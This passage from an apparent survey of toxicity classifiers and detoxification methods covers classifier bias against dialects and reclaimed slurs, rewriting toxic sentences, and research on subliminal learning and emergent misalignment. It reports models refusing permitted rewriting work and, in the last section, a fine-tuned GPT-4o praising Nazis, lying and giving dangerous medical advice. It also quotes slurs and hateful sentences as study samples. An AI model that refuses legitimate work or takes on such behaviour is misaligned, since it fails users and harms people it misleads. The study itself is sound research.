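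Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, instead changed how the model chooses each token. They trained an "expert" model on comments that no annotator had called toxic and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. The main model's probability P for each possible next token then becomes proportional to

P × (P⁺ / P⁻)ᵅ,

where P⁺ is the expert's probability for the token, P⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength of the effect.

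Suppose α is 2, as in the main experiment, and the anti-expert gives "mudblood" four times the probability that the expert does. The weight of "mudblood" falls to a sixteenth of what it was. But bigots also write about muggle-borns, so "muggle-born" may be more common in toxic comments too. If the anti-expert gives it twice the expert's probability, the weight of the polite word falls to a quarter.

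With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the method reduced the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128. Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged the new text less toxic than plain GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, perhaps because most continuations of harmless prompts are harmless anyway.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, introduced a method, TIDE, that needs no extra language models. It adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first converts tokens into, until the continuation gets a low score:

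1. The model writes a continuation from the prompt's embeddings, X, and the classifier gives it a score, Φ(X).
2. The program adds a little random noise, μU, to the embeddings and scores a new continuation. It does this several times.
3. It averages [(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ] × U over these attempts. The result, g, points roughly in the direction that increases toxicity fastest.
4. It moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction, keeping them close to the originals.
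5. It repeats these steps until the score falls below 0.5.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, generating three continuations of each. For a large version of GPT-2, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%, after an average of about three rounds of adjustment. Liu and colleagues' method reduced it only to 56.2% in the same test. The adjusted embeddings still corresponded to the original tokens, so anyone reading the prompt would see no change.

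The 0.3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE runs until a classifier's score falls below 0.5, and the test then counts scores above 0.5 from the same classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias checked the results with a different classifier, and TIDE still did better than competing methods at similar levels of fluency, but two classifiers can make the same mistakes. Saglam and Kalogerias expect further progress to come from better objectives rather than better ways of adjusting embeddings.

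### The cost to dialects and identity terms

In 2021, two research groups found that detoxification did the most damage to text by and about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

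"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tested detoxification methods on GPT-2. A method that changes the model's internal states raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, but by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. Another method increased that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting.

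Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered training text. The filtered models were worse at predicting text about female actors than text about male actors, although the original model had been equally good at both. The strictest filter also damaged the model in general, reducing its accuracy on a standard test of word prediction from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Many of the remaining high scores were mistakes. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues showed people the highest-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models, and these readers judged most of the texts harmless. As engineers remove more toxic text, false alarms make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, so a further fall in the score may not mean that the model has improved.

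The classifier can also create an apparent difference in toxicity between dialects. After strict filtering, the toxicity probability was 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for prompts in White-Aligned English. Human raters found very little toxicity in either case, with averages of 0.02 and 0.04.

These experiments used small, obsolete models, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones. But some of the classifiers' errors persisted. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, including Perspective, by replacing minority terms in sentences with majority ones. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, one classifier marked 8% of harmless examples as toxic and another marked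 31%.

The bigger change since then is in how developers state the rules. Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and platforms are turning to language models that can follow a written policy. For example, a policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) states that direct quotes for analysis are not inherently toxic. A platform can add an exception like this by writing a sentence instead of relabelling thousands of comments, but this only helps if the model applies the exception correctly.

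### An audit of reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang tested whether language models can recognise reclaimed slurs. They used 300 social media posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. At least five members of the targeted community had annotated each post, and the majority decided whether the use counted as reclaimed or derogatory. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

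Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, with Perspective for comparison. They measured each system's agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the slur for women and lowest for the slur for Black people, where nearly every system scored below zero.

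Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models. One of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, not to moderate social media posts, but platforms increasingly reuse such systems for other jobs. Several of the models, including GPT-4o from 2024, were old by the time of the audit, and the best current models might do better.

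The low agreement is partly due to a difference in instructions. The annotators had to assume that each post's author belonged to the targeted group, but the basic prompt didn't ask the models to do so. The annotators also disagreed with one another, which limits how closely any model could agree with them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the study that collected the annotations, their agreement about whether a use was reclaimed was 0.211 for the slur for women and −0.025 for the slur for Black people, on a scale where 0 again means chance-level agreement.

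Chance and Chang then gave the models definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told them to assume the author was a member of the group. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 improved, but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. The improvement may have come from the information about the author as much as from the definitions.

ShieldGemma is a moderation system that scores how likely a text is to violate a policy. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after a line was added to the policy exempting reclaimed language. F1 combines precision, the share of posts labelled reclaimed that were reclaimed, with recall, the share of reclaimed posts that the system found.

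This apparently large improvement came mostly from ShieldGemma becoming more lenient. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the slur for Black people, the falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the slur for women, the score fell more for derogatory uses than for reclaimed ones.

F1 rewards leniency here because most of the posts were reclaimed. A system that labelled every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, which gives

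F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74.

So a system that never flagged anything would have beaten ShieldGemma, even with the improved policy.

### Quoted slurs

A classifier may treat a teacher who explains that "mudblood" is a slur the same way as someone who uses the word as an insult. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with replies that repeat a hateful claim to reject it, such as "The idea that muggle-borns steal their magic is an old prejudice."

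GPT-4 misclassified the mention as a use in 20% of these replies. It wrongly classified 9% of them as hate speech, compared with 20% for Perspective's toxicity score. Across replies to hate speech and to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of those where it had misclassified a mention as a use, and 4.5% of the others. Explaining the distinction between use and mention in the prompt reduced the errors.

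Most of these replies repeated claims, not slurs. Chance and Chang's audit gives more direct evidence about slurs, because the models also had to classify how each post used the word. The eight options included quoting it, discussing it and answering someone else's insult. Without definitions, the models matched the annotators' majority answer for 23% to 35% of the posts. With definitions, the best model reached 41%, while WildChat fell from 28% to 5%. The annotators often disagreed about this question too, so some answers that differed from the majority may not be wrong.

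Whether a quoted slur should get a high score depends on what the score is for. If Jeshion and Hom are right that quoting a slur derogates no one, a system meant to detect derogation should give the teacher's sentence a low score. A classifier that estimates how many readers would object might be right to score it fairly high, but deleting the sentence because of that score would be a mistake.

### Polite hate

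A tool that looks for offensive words will probably miss "Muggle-borns are inferior to other wizards", because the insult is in the claim. Hartmann and colleagues' results mostly support this prediction. The table shows how much hateful text each service missed in two collections. The first contains mainly hateful statements without slurs or swearing, many written by a language model, and the second contains more explicit comments by people.

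| Service | Implicit hate missed | Explicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75.4% | 20.9% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 28.1% |
| Amazon | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| Google | 35.5% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 25.6% |

Google's service missed relatively little because it flagged so much, including 39% of the harmless texts in the first collection and 58% in the second. OpenAI's service missed slightly less implicit hate than Google's while flagging only 6% of the harmless texts in that collection.

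Perspective performed better than the 75.4% figure suggests. Given one random hateful text and one random harmless text from the first collection, it would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. It often ranks the pair correctly but scores both texts below 0.5. A platform could catch more implicit hate by lowering the threshold, but it would also get more false alarms.

This makes it risky to use Perspective to judge whether detoxification works on implicit hate. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the expert and anti-expert method with a small version of GPT-2. Perspective scored all continuations of ordinary prompts below 0.5, and 98.5% of continuations of prompts designed to elicit implicit hate. They treat the difference as evidence that the method is less reliable against implicit hate. But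 Perspective misses most implicit hate at that threshold, so the true success rate could be much lower than 98.5%.

### Words, labels or missing context

Classifiers can react to a word's spelling rather than its meaning. One post in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* used a British slang word for cigarettes that is spelled like a slur for gay men. Perspective's identity-attack score for the post was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it. The case resembles Stojnić and Lepore's examples of innocent words that sound like slurs, but it isn't evidence for their theory, because a classifier's reliance on spelling doesn't show why people take offence.

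The reliance on words often comes from the training labels. Xu and colleagues point out that annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. They add that many toxic comments are about minorities, so words such as "gay" appear disproportionately often in text rightly labelled toxic. In one collection that Hartmann and colleagues used, annotators had labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for minorities. A classifier trained on data like this could get most of those sentences right by flagging the words alone. Better labels and more harmless examples should reduce these errors.

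Better labels wouldn't be enough to score reclaimed slurs accurately, because the text often doesn't reveal who wrote it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, annotators answered the reporting question twice for each post, first supposing the author belonged to the targeted group and then supposing the author didn't. For the slur for Black people, Perspective's score differed from the share of annotators who said yes by 0.42 on average when they imagined a Black author, and by 0.14 when they imagined a non-Black author. Perspective gives each text one score, so it can't match both sets of answers when they differ.

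A platform could give the classifier more context, such as the author's profile and earlier posts. This would probably help, but it wouldn't produce a single right answer. Even when the annotators all assumed the author was a member of the group, they agreed only slightly better than chance about which posts to report.

Polite hate is different because readers can usually recognise it from the text alone. Hartmann and colleagues found that pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful sentences, which suggests that the services were partly adding up the tone of individual words. A model that scores the meaning of the whole claim should do better. Until scores reflect that meaning, methods that minimise them can replace one insult with another. If TIDE steered a model away from "mudblood" and the model wrote "Muggle-borns are inferior" instead, the score could easily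 be below 0.5, the point at which TIDE stops.

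## Rewriting toxic sentences and training texts

Text detoxification means rewriting a sentence so that it has a low toxicity score but the same content as the original. The content must stay the same because the easiest way to lower a text's toxicity score is to write about something else. Anyone who attempts detoxification assumes that offensiveness can be separated from meaning, so the sentences that people and programs fail to rewrite are informative.

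Models usually learn to rewrite toxic sentences from pairs of toxic and non-toxic versions. For *ParaDetox*, an English collection presented in 2022, crowd workers rewrote toxic online comments, and other workers checked whether the content was the same and whether the new sentence was still offensive. In one pair, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" became "so why would anyone believe this person?" The rewrite keeps the question but drops the reason "moron" gave for not believing the person, so the two sentences have the same content only if that reason doesn't count as content.

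### Measuring whether the content is the same

Researchers mostly compare the sentences' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. Developers train embedding programs so that sentences with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. If a is the list for the original and b is the list for the rewrite, their similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists. Identical sentences score 1, and unrelated ones usually score much lower.

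This measure rewards keeping everything in the original, including the insult, so a program that changes nothing gets a perfect score. The table shows the results Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Text Detoxification* for 671 ParaDetox test sentences, with similarity multiplied by 100.

| Who or what rewrote the sentences | Rewrites a classifier judged non-toxic | Similarity to the original |
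|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5% | 77.3 |
| YOPO, a small model trained on ParaDetox | 82.3% | 89.4 |
| DetoxLLM, a model trained on pairs written by ChatGPT | 95.4% | 59.2 |
| Yu and colleagues' best model | 96.0% | 82.4 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their model preserves meaning better than people do. Its scores are weak evidence for this, because its training reward included similarity to the original sentence. YOPO scored even higher, and it also left the most sentences toxic.

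People do sometimes lose content when they rewrite toxic sentences, so Yu and colleagues discarded training pairs whose similarity was below 0.5. But they also gave some models five example rewrites to imitate, and one of these turns a complaint that the Catholic Church welcomes unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people into "The church is full of unrighteous people". This drops the original's criticism of the church's priorities and insults its members instead.

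A second way to measure content is to compare the output with a reference, which is a rewrite that a person has already produced. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, combined the two comparisons in a benchmark covering nine languages:

content score = 0.4 × cos(original, output) + 0.6 × cos(output, reference).

Suppose the reference for the sentence about the moron is "so why would anyone believe this person?", and a model writes "so why would anyone believe someone so ill-informed?" If the output's similarity is 0.85 to the original and 0.70 to the reference, it scores 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.76. An output identical to the reference might have a similarity of 0.80 to the original, and would score 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92. (These similarities are invented.) The second output scores higher, although the first keeps more of the reason for disbelief.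 Whoever wrote the reference decided what to leave out, and this measure gives higher scores to models that leave out the same things.

Protasov and colleagues tested the measures against human ratings of 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems. Native speakers had judged, yes or no, whether each rewrite kept the meaning of the original. In five of the nine languages, similarity to the original alone matched these judgments better than the two-part measure did. This surprised the researchers, but it makes sense that the reference added little, since the raters had been comparing each rewrite with the original.

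Even human ratings don't settle whether a slur's contempt is part of its meaning. A rater who says that "Hermione is muggle-born" keeps the meaning of "Hermione is a mudblood" may think the contempt was never part of the meaning, or may think it was a part that the rewrite was supposed to remove. Hom and May would say that the rewrite does not keep the meaning. Researchers could find out what raters have in mind by asking them separately what the writer reports and what the writer thinks of the people involved.

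Most benchmarks then multiply the content score by scores for non-toxicity and fluency. The product is low if any of the three is low, so a model can't score well by copying the original or refusing to answer. In the same tests by Yu and colleagues, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences, even when given five examples.

### When deleting a word is enough

If an insult were always an optional extra, like "damn" in "that damn dog", an annotator could delete it and leave the rest alone. Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026), in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, recorded how often this worked. Two native speakers of Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, detoxified 701 texts from social media, changing as little as possible, and a third checked their work. They labelled each change as follows:

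| Change | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the toxic word | 60 | 9% |
| Rewriting part or all of the text | 607 | 87% |
| Both | 34 | 5% |

So deletion alone was rarely enough, even for annotators told to change little. This suggests that offensive words usually contribute something to their sentences besides offence. It doesn't show that the offence is inseparable from that contribution, because "rewriting" includes small substitutions. Replacing "mudblood" with "muggle-born", for example, would have counted as rewriting.

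The instructions that Alimova and colleagues gave to commercial language models contain three examples that illustrate the difference. In English, they are roughly:

- "You sit there enjoying yourself, you fool! I'm speechless!" becomes "You sit there enjoying yourself! I'm speechless!"
- "Only the grave can cure beasts like that!" becomes "Nothing can cure people like that!"
- "What a stupid person you are!" becomes "You're wrong!"

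In the first example, "you fool" is only a form of address, so removing it leaves the complaint intact. In the second, "people" refers to the same individuals as "beasts", but the claim that they are beyond help remains. In the third, the insult is the whole claim, and the rewrite replaces it with a different one, since clever people are sometimes wrong too.

Deletion does better on automatic measures than the annotators' choices suggest. A program that removed every word on a list of toxic words scored an average of 0.895 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.812 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat and 0.860 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This may be partly because the program left a sentence unchanged when it found no listed word. It scored lower on non-toxicity, at 0.800, while both language models scored above 0.9.

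The annotators' own rewrites had the highest similarity, at 0.952, whereas in the English results people scored below most of the models. The two studies used different embedding programs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the Tatar annotators were told to change little, which probably explains much of the reversal. If so, a similarity score partly measures how lightly someone edits.

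### Texts that people could not rewrite

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, call a text non-detoxifiable if no one can remove its toxicity without changing its meaning. Their system, DetoxLLM, produces a polite version of such a text anyway, and a second program warns the user that the meaning may have changed.

The test of this second program used ParaDetox sentences that annotators had rewritten, paired with those rewrites, and sentences they had marked as impossible to rewrite, paired with DetoxLLM's output. The program classified 82.7% of the pairs correctly, while six existing programs for recognising paraphrases scored between 29.0% and 79.3%. One of the six was right exactly half the time and had an F1 of 66.6%, about what it would get by calling every pair a paraphrase if half of them were.

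General tools for comparing meanings can therefore be unreliable at this task. But the test may overstate how well the new program works. People wrote all the rewrites that were supposed to keep the meaning, and a model wrote all the others, so the program could have done well partly by recognising the model's style.

Detoxifying a text can reverse its meaning. Khondaker and colleagues tried several models on 15 texts with partly masked swear words. One text used a vulgar word to say how bad a place was, and a smaller model turned it into "This place is truly amazing, in case you were wondering." DetoxLLM wrote that the place was "quite unpleasant", which is still a criticism, but a much milder one. They judged that DetoxLLM kept the meaning and removed the toxicity in 12 of the 15 texts, and that the smaller model did both in eight.

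We can't use the collections to estimate what share of toxic texts are impossible to rewrite, because their makers select the texts in advance. *MultiParaDetox* (2024), which extends the ParaDetox method to other languages, excludes sentences in which at least half the words are toxic keywords. It also lets annotators skip texts they can't rewrite. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) covers only vulgar or profane language and leaves out deep insults and hatred towards groups.

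The second collection started with 12,324 toxic sentences in five languages and contains rewrites of 5,291 of them. Each language has between 1,000 and 1,181 rewrites, so the annotators may have stopped when they had enough. The other 57% of the sentences were therefore not necessarily impossible to rewrite. In Chinese, annotators rewrote 1,000 of 1,380 sentences, so at least 72% were possible to rewrite by the annotators' standards.

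These choices are reasonable for building a training set, but they make offence look separable from content more often than it is. A sentence like "Muggle-borns are inferior to other wizards" would not enter the second collection. Doing well on such a benchmark shows that a model can separate offence from content in sentences where people had already done so.

Replacing the annotators with language models adds another kind of selection. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) automated the ParaDetox steps, and the model refused to rewrite some of the texts. A second, more detailed prompt reduced the refusals but did not eliminate them. A refusal is poor evidence that a text cannot be detoxified, since it may only reflect the model's safety training.

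### Three rewrites by hand

The difficulty depends on where the insult is. Consider a slur, a thick term and a polite insult.

Replacing the slur in "That mudblood came top in Potions again" can give "That muggle-born student came top in Potions again." A reader still learns who came top, in which subject, that it has happened before, and that the student's parents aren't wizards. The rewrite removes the speaker's contempt and, on Hom and May's account, part of the claim. Deleting the slur instead would give "That student came top in Potions again", which on every account loses the information about the student's parents.

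The thick term in "The headmaster's letter to Neville was cruel" is harder to replace. "The letter was critical" is too weak, because a critical letter can be kind. "The letter upset Neville" could be true of a fair and gentle letter, and it could be false of a cruel one, since Neville may not have read it yet. A better rewrite would be "The letter listed every exam Neville had failed and told him that his parents would be ashamed." That describes what the headmaster did without calling it cruel, but the editor has to know what was in the letter, which isn't in the original sentence.

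*Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace tool that rewrites toxic messages with only the sentence to work from. In one message, the sender asks whether a colleague even read the requirements and calls the work "a mess and a waste of everyone's time". In the polite version, the sender is "not sure the current version fully aligns with the requirements" and asks for a revision. The paper describes this as preserving the core task while removing the "global negative judgment", but that judgement was the main thing the sender asserted. A colleague who received the polite version could reasonably think the work needed only small corrections.

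Another of their examples changes a fact. The tool rewrites the sarcastic message "Sure, let's ignore the data again like we did last quarter" as a worry that the team is underusing last quarter's data. In the original, last quarter is when the team ignored data, which could have come from any period. Despite such changes, the tool's rewrites averaged 0.93 on a similarity measure that compares sentences token by token. An independent classifier judged only 71.2% of them non-toxic, so some of the similarity may again come from sentences that the tool barely changed.

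"Muggle-borns are inferior to other wizards" has no good rewrite. "Muggle-borns have less magical ability than other wizards" sounds more scientific but is still an insult. "Some wizards think muggle-borns are inferior" is acceptable, but it reports the prejudice instead of asserting it, and is true, whereas the original is false. "Wizards come from many backgrounds" keeps only the topic.

Of the three, only the slur has a rewrite that is harmless, accurate and possible to produce from the sentence alone. Even then, the rewrite is harmless only if the rest of the sentence is. Changing "Mudbloods are ruining the school" to "Muggle-borns are ruining the school" removes the slur but leaves an insult in politer words.

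### Rewriting a corpus before training

Rewriting training data is attractive because a strict filter, like the one Welbl and colleagues tried, discards most of the text. If a program could rewrite the discarded documents instead, a model might learn what they report without learning to imitate their language.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, built a program for this and applied it to a collection of hateful statements about social groups. It works in three stages:

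1. A language model receives each text with an instruction to turn harmful content into acceptable content.
2. As the model writes, the program compares its probabilities for the next token with those of a small model trained on the toxic texts. It then lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most.
3. The program produces 18 versions of each text, with varying amounts of randomness, and keeps the one with the highest ranking score.

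The strength of the second stage depends on how much the two models disagree. If δ is the difference between their probabilities, the program calculates

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)),

which is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. A larger α makes the program suppress more tokens and suppress each of them more strongly. As with the method of Liu and colleagues, this could penalise "muggle-born" as well as "mudblood".

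The ranking score in the third stage is

score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity,

where a classifier called Detoxify supplies the toxicity score, and similarity compares the embeddings of the rewrite and the original. Shao and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two goals equal weight. Here is how the formula might rank three versions of the sentence about Potions, with invented scores:

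| Version | Toxicity | Similarity | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That mudblood got the best mark in Potions again. | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.530 | 0.702 |
| That muggle-born student came top in Potions again. | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| That student came top in Potions again. | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.857 |

With λ at 0.5, the program chooses the last version, which omits the information about the student's parents. It would choose the accurate version if λ were 0.3. It rejects that version at 0.5 because the classifier gives "muggle-born" a slightly raised toxicity score, as real classifiers often do with "gay" and "Muslim". Scoring errors like this can remove accurate information from the training data.

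Some of the actual rewrites leave out this kind of information. A remark about noisy Black women no longer mentions that they are Black. A threat to stab a Muslim family becomes a wish to "intervene harshly", with no mention of their religion.

### What happened to the models

To measure the effect, Shao and colleagues trained several models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They gave each model hateful or prejudiced prompts and scored 25 continuations per prompt. These are the results for GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on prompts about the kinds of groups that the rewritten texts covered. The diversity figures are the number of different words, or three-word sequences, divided by the length of the text.

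| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Perplexity of the continuations | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Diversity of words | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Diversity of three-word sequences | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test | 31.8% | 30.8% |

The fall in toxicity is large, and the best competing method lowered it only to 0.42. Toxicity also fell for prompts about disability, which the rewritten texts did not target. In a test set that included these prompts, it fell from 0.40 to 0.19. However, the continuations were blander and less fluent. They were more repetitive and had a higher perplexity, which means they were harder for a second language model to predict.

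The knowledge test is not very informative for GPT2-XL, because guessing among its four options would give 25%. Llama 3.1, which started with a higher score, fell from 47.2% to 44.2%, a modest loss but a larger one than the GPT2-XL result suggests.

Shao and colleagues present the method as a way to clean a pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns language, but every model they tested had already been pretrained on ordinary text, including toxic material. The experiment shows that a few hundred rewritten texts can change how such a model writes, but it doesn't show what a model would be like if it had never seen the originals, or whether the method would preserve enough information across billions of documents.

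The toxicity results also depend on the classifier, Detoxify, which helped choose the rewrites and then scored the models trained on them. Any insult it misses could go undetected at both stages. One test prompt states that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it. After training, a Llama 2 model continued it with "that's how I see it," which endorses the claim without using any rude words.

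The rewritten texts contain similar cases. In one, a statement that Jews are in charge, originally made with a slur, becomes "the Jews have taken control". The program has replaced the slur with its neutral counterpart and kept an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Another still describes feeling uneasy when a Black man enters the writer's bookshop. A model that learns from these texts may learn to express the same prejudice politely. (Data with no harmful content at all can also change a model's values, which is a separate problem.)

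Elsewhere the program removed the claim along with the insult. It rewrote a vulgar complaint about how much foreigners annoy the writer as "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on," which reverses the complaint or at best makes it ambiguous. That might be an improvement for training a harmless model, but it doesn't preserve the content of the original.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes weakens tone, sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetorical effect, and that they relied mainly on automatic measures of quality. If contempt is a second layer of a slur's meaning, the method should weaken some of these things. But it can't remove a bigot's contempt without also softening the anger of a muggle-born student who describes being called a mudblood, and it might replace the word itself. A model trained on the rewritten text would have less evidence that "mudblood"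 is an insult, and might be worse at recognising the insult.

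## Training data that changes a model's values without harmful content

Rewriting a corpus protects a model only if harmful texts influence it through their harmful content. Two findings from 2025 cast doubt on this. Models acquired preferences from lists of numbers, and models trained to write insecure computer code started praising Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

### Learning a preference from numbers

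Cloud and colleagues (2025) described the first effect in *Subliminal Learning*. A "teacher" model with some trait writes text that is unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model that trains on the text acquires the trait anyway. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. The teacher receives an instruction to love a particular animal, such as the wolf.
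2. It continues lists of random three-digit numbers. Given "145, 267, 389", it might write "412, 533, 654".
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, until 10,000 valid answers remain.
4. The student, a copy of the same model, trains on these lists without ever receiving the teacher's instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

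Before training, a small Alibaba model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with the most favourable settings, it mentioned them in 50.4% when given its usual prompt.

Neither a toxicity classifier nor a person would object to a list of numbers such as "412, 533, 654". A student model that picks up its teacher's fondness for wolves from such lists is harmless, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found misaligned behaviour could pass to a student as well. The effect mostly requires the teacher and the student to start as the same model, so the lists don't seem to contain a code for "wolf" that any careful reader could learn.

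### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and many of the same weights affect everything it writes. For example, a model with only two weights, p and q, might write the number p + q and have a preference for owls of strength p.

| Model | p | q | Number it writes | Fondness for owls |
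|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Student after training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The student trains only to write the same number as the teacher. Because p and q affect the number equally, training changes them equally, and the student ends up with half the teacher's fondness for owls. In a different base model, fondness for owls might equal p − q, and the same training would leave it at zero.

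The general argument works the same way. Let δ be the list of small changes that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is approximately ηJᵀJδ, where η sets its size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

δ·(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

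which is never negative. So the student first moves partly in the teacher's direction, provided that the teacher's change affects the outputs at all.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the first training step, and real training takes many. The evidence that the alignment lasts beyond that step comes mainly from small image classifiers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which a teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student sees only images of random noise, and learns only to copy some extra outputs that the teacher's training ignored. It still becomes substantially better than chance at recognising digits, but only if it and the teacher started with the same weights.

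The theorem doesn't directly cover the wolf experiment either, because an instruction changes what the teacher writes without changing its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, much as activation steering does, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why the preference rarely passes between them.

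Models may link particular animals to particular numbers, so that making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. These links were an earlier explanation for the effect, but they can't fully explain it, because it persists when student models train only on numbers without such links. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that the links are easy to mismeasure in models that split a number into several tokens.

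In language models, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The preference was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or vanished when the prompt before the test questions differed from the one used in training, and they did not find it in Meta's Llama 3.1.

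Calling subliminal learning in general an "artifact" seems too strong, since the digit experiment doesn't need LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found strong, consistent effects through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public. But this particular effect probably poses little risk to a developer who trains one model on text from an unrelated model.

### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

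In the second discovery, the training text is meaningful and even harmful, but the model also learns kinds of harmful behavior that the text doesn't contain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and an assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

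A second model measured this by rating each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most answers were still acceptable, even to the questions that showed the effect best.

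Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

The second control matters more for screening. A programmer who hides a flaw in a client's software deceives the client, while one who writes the same flawed code for a lecturer is helping. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational version was safe because an assistant wouldn't have to be malicious to write it. If so, the same code can teach a model different values depending on the apparent intention behind it, and a filter that checks only the code can't distinguish the two datasets.

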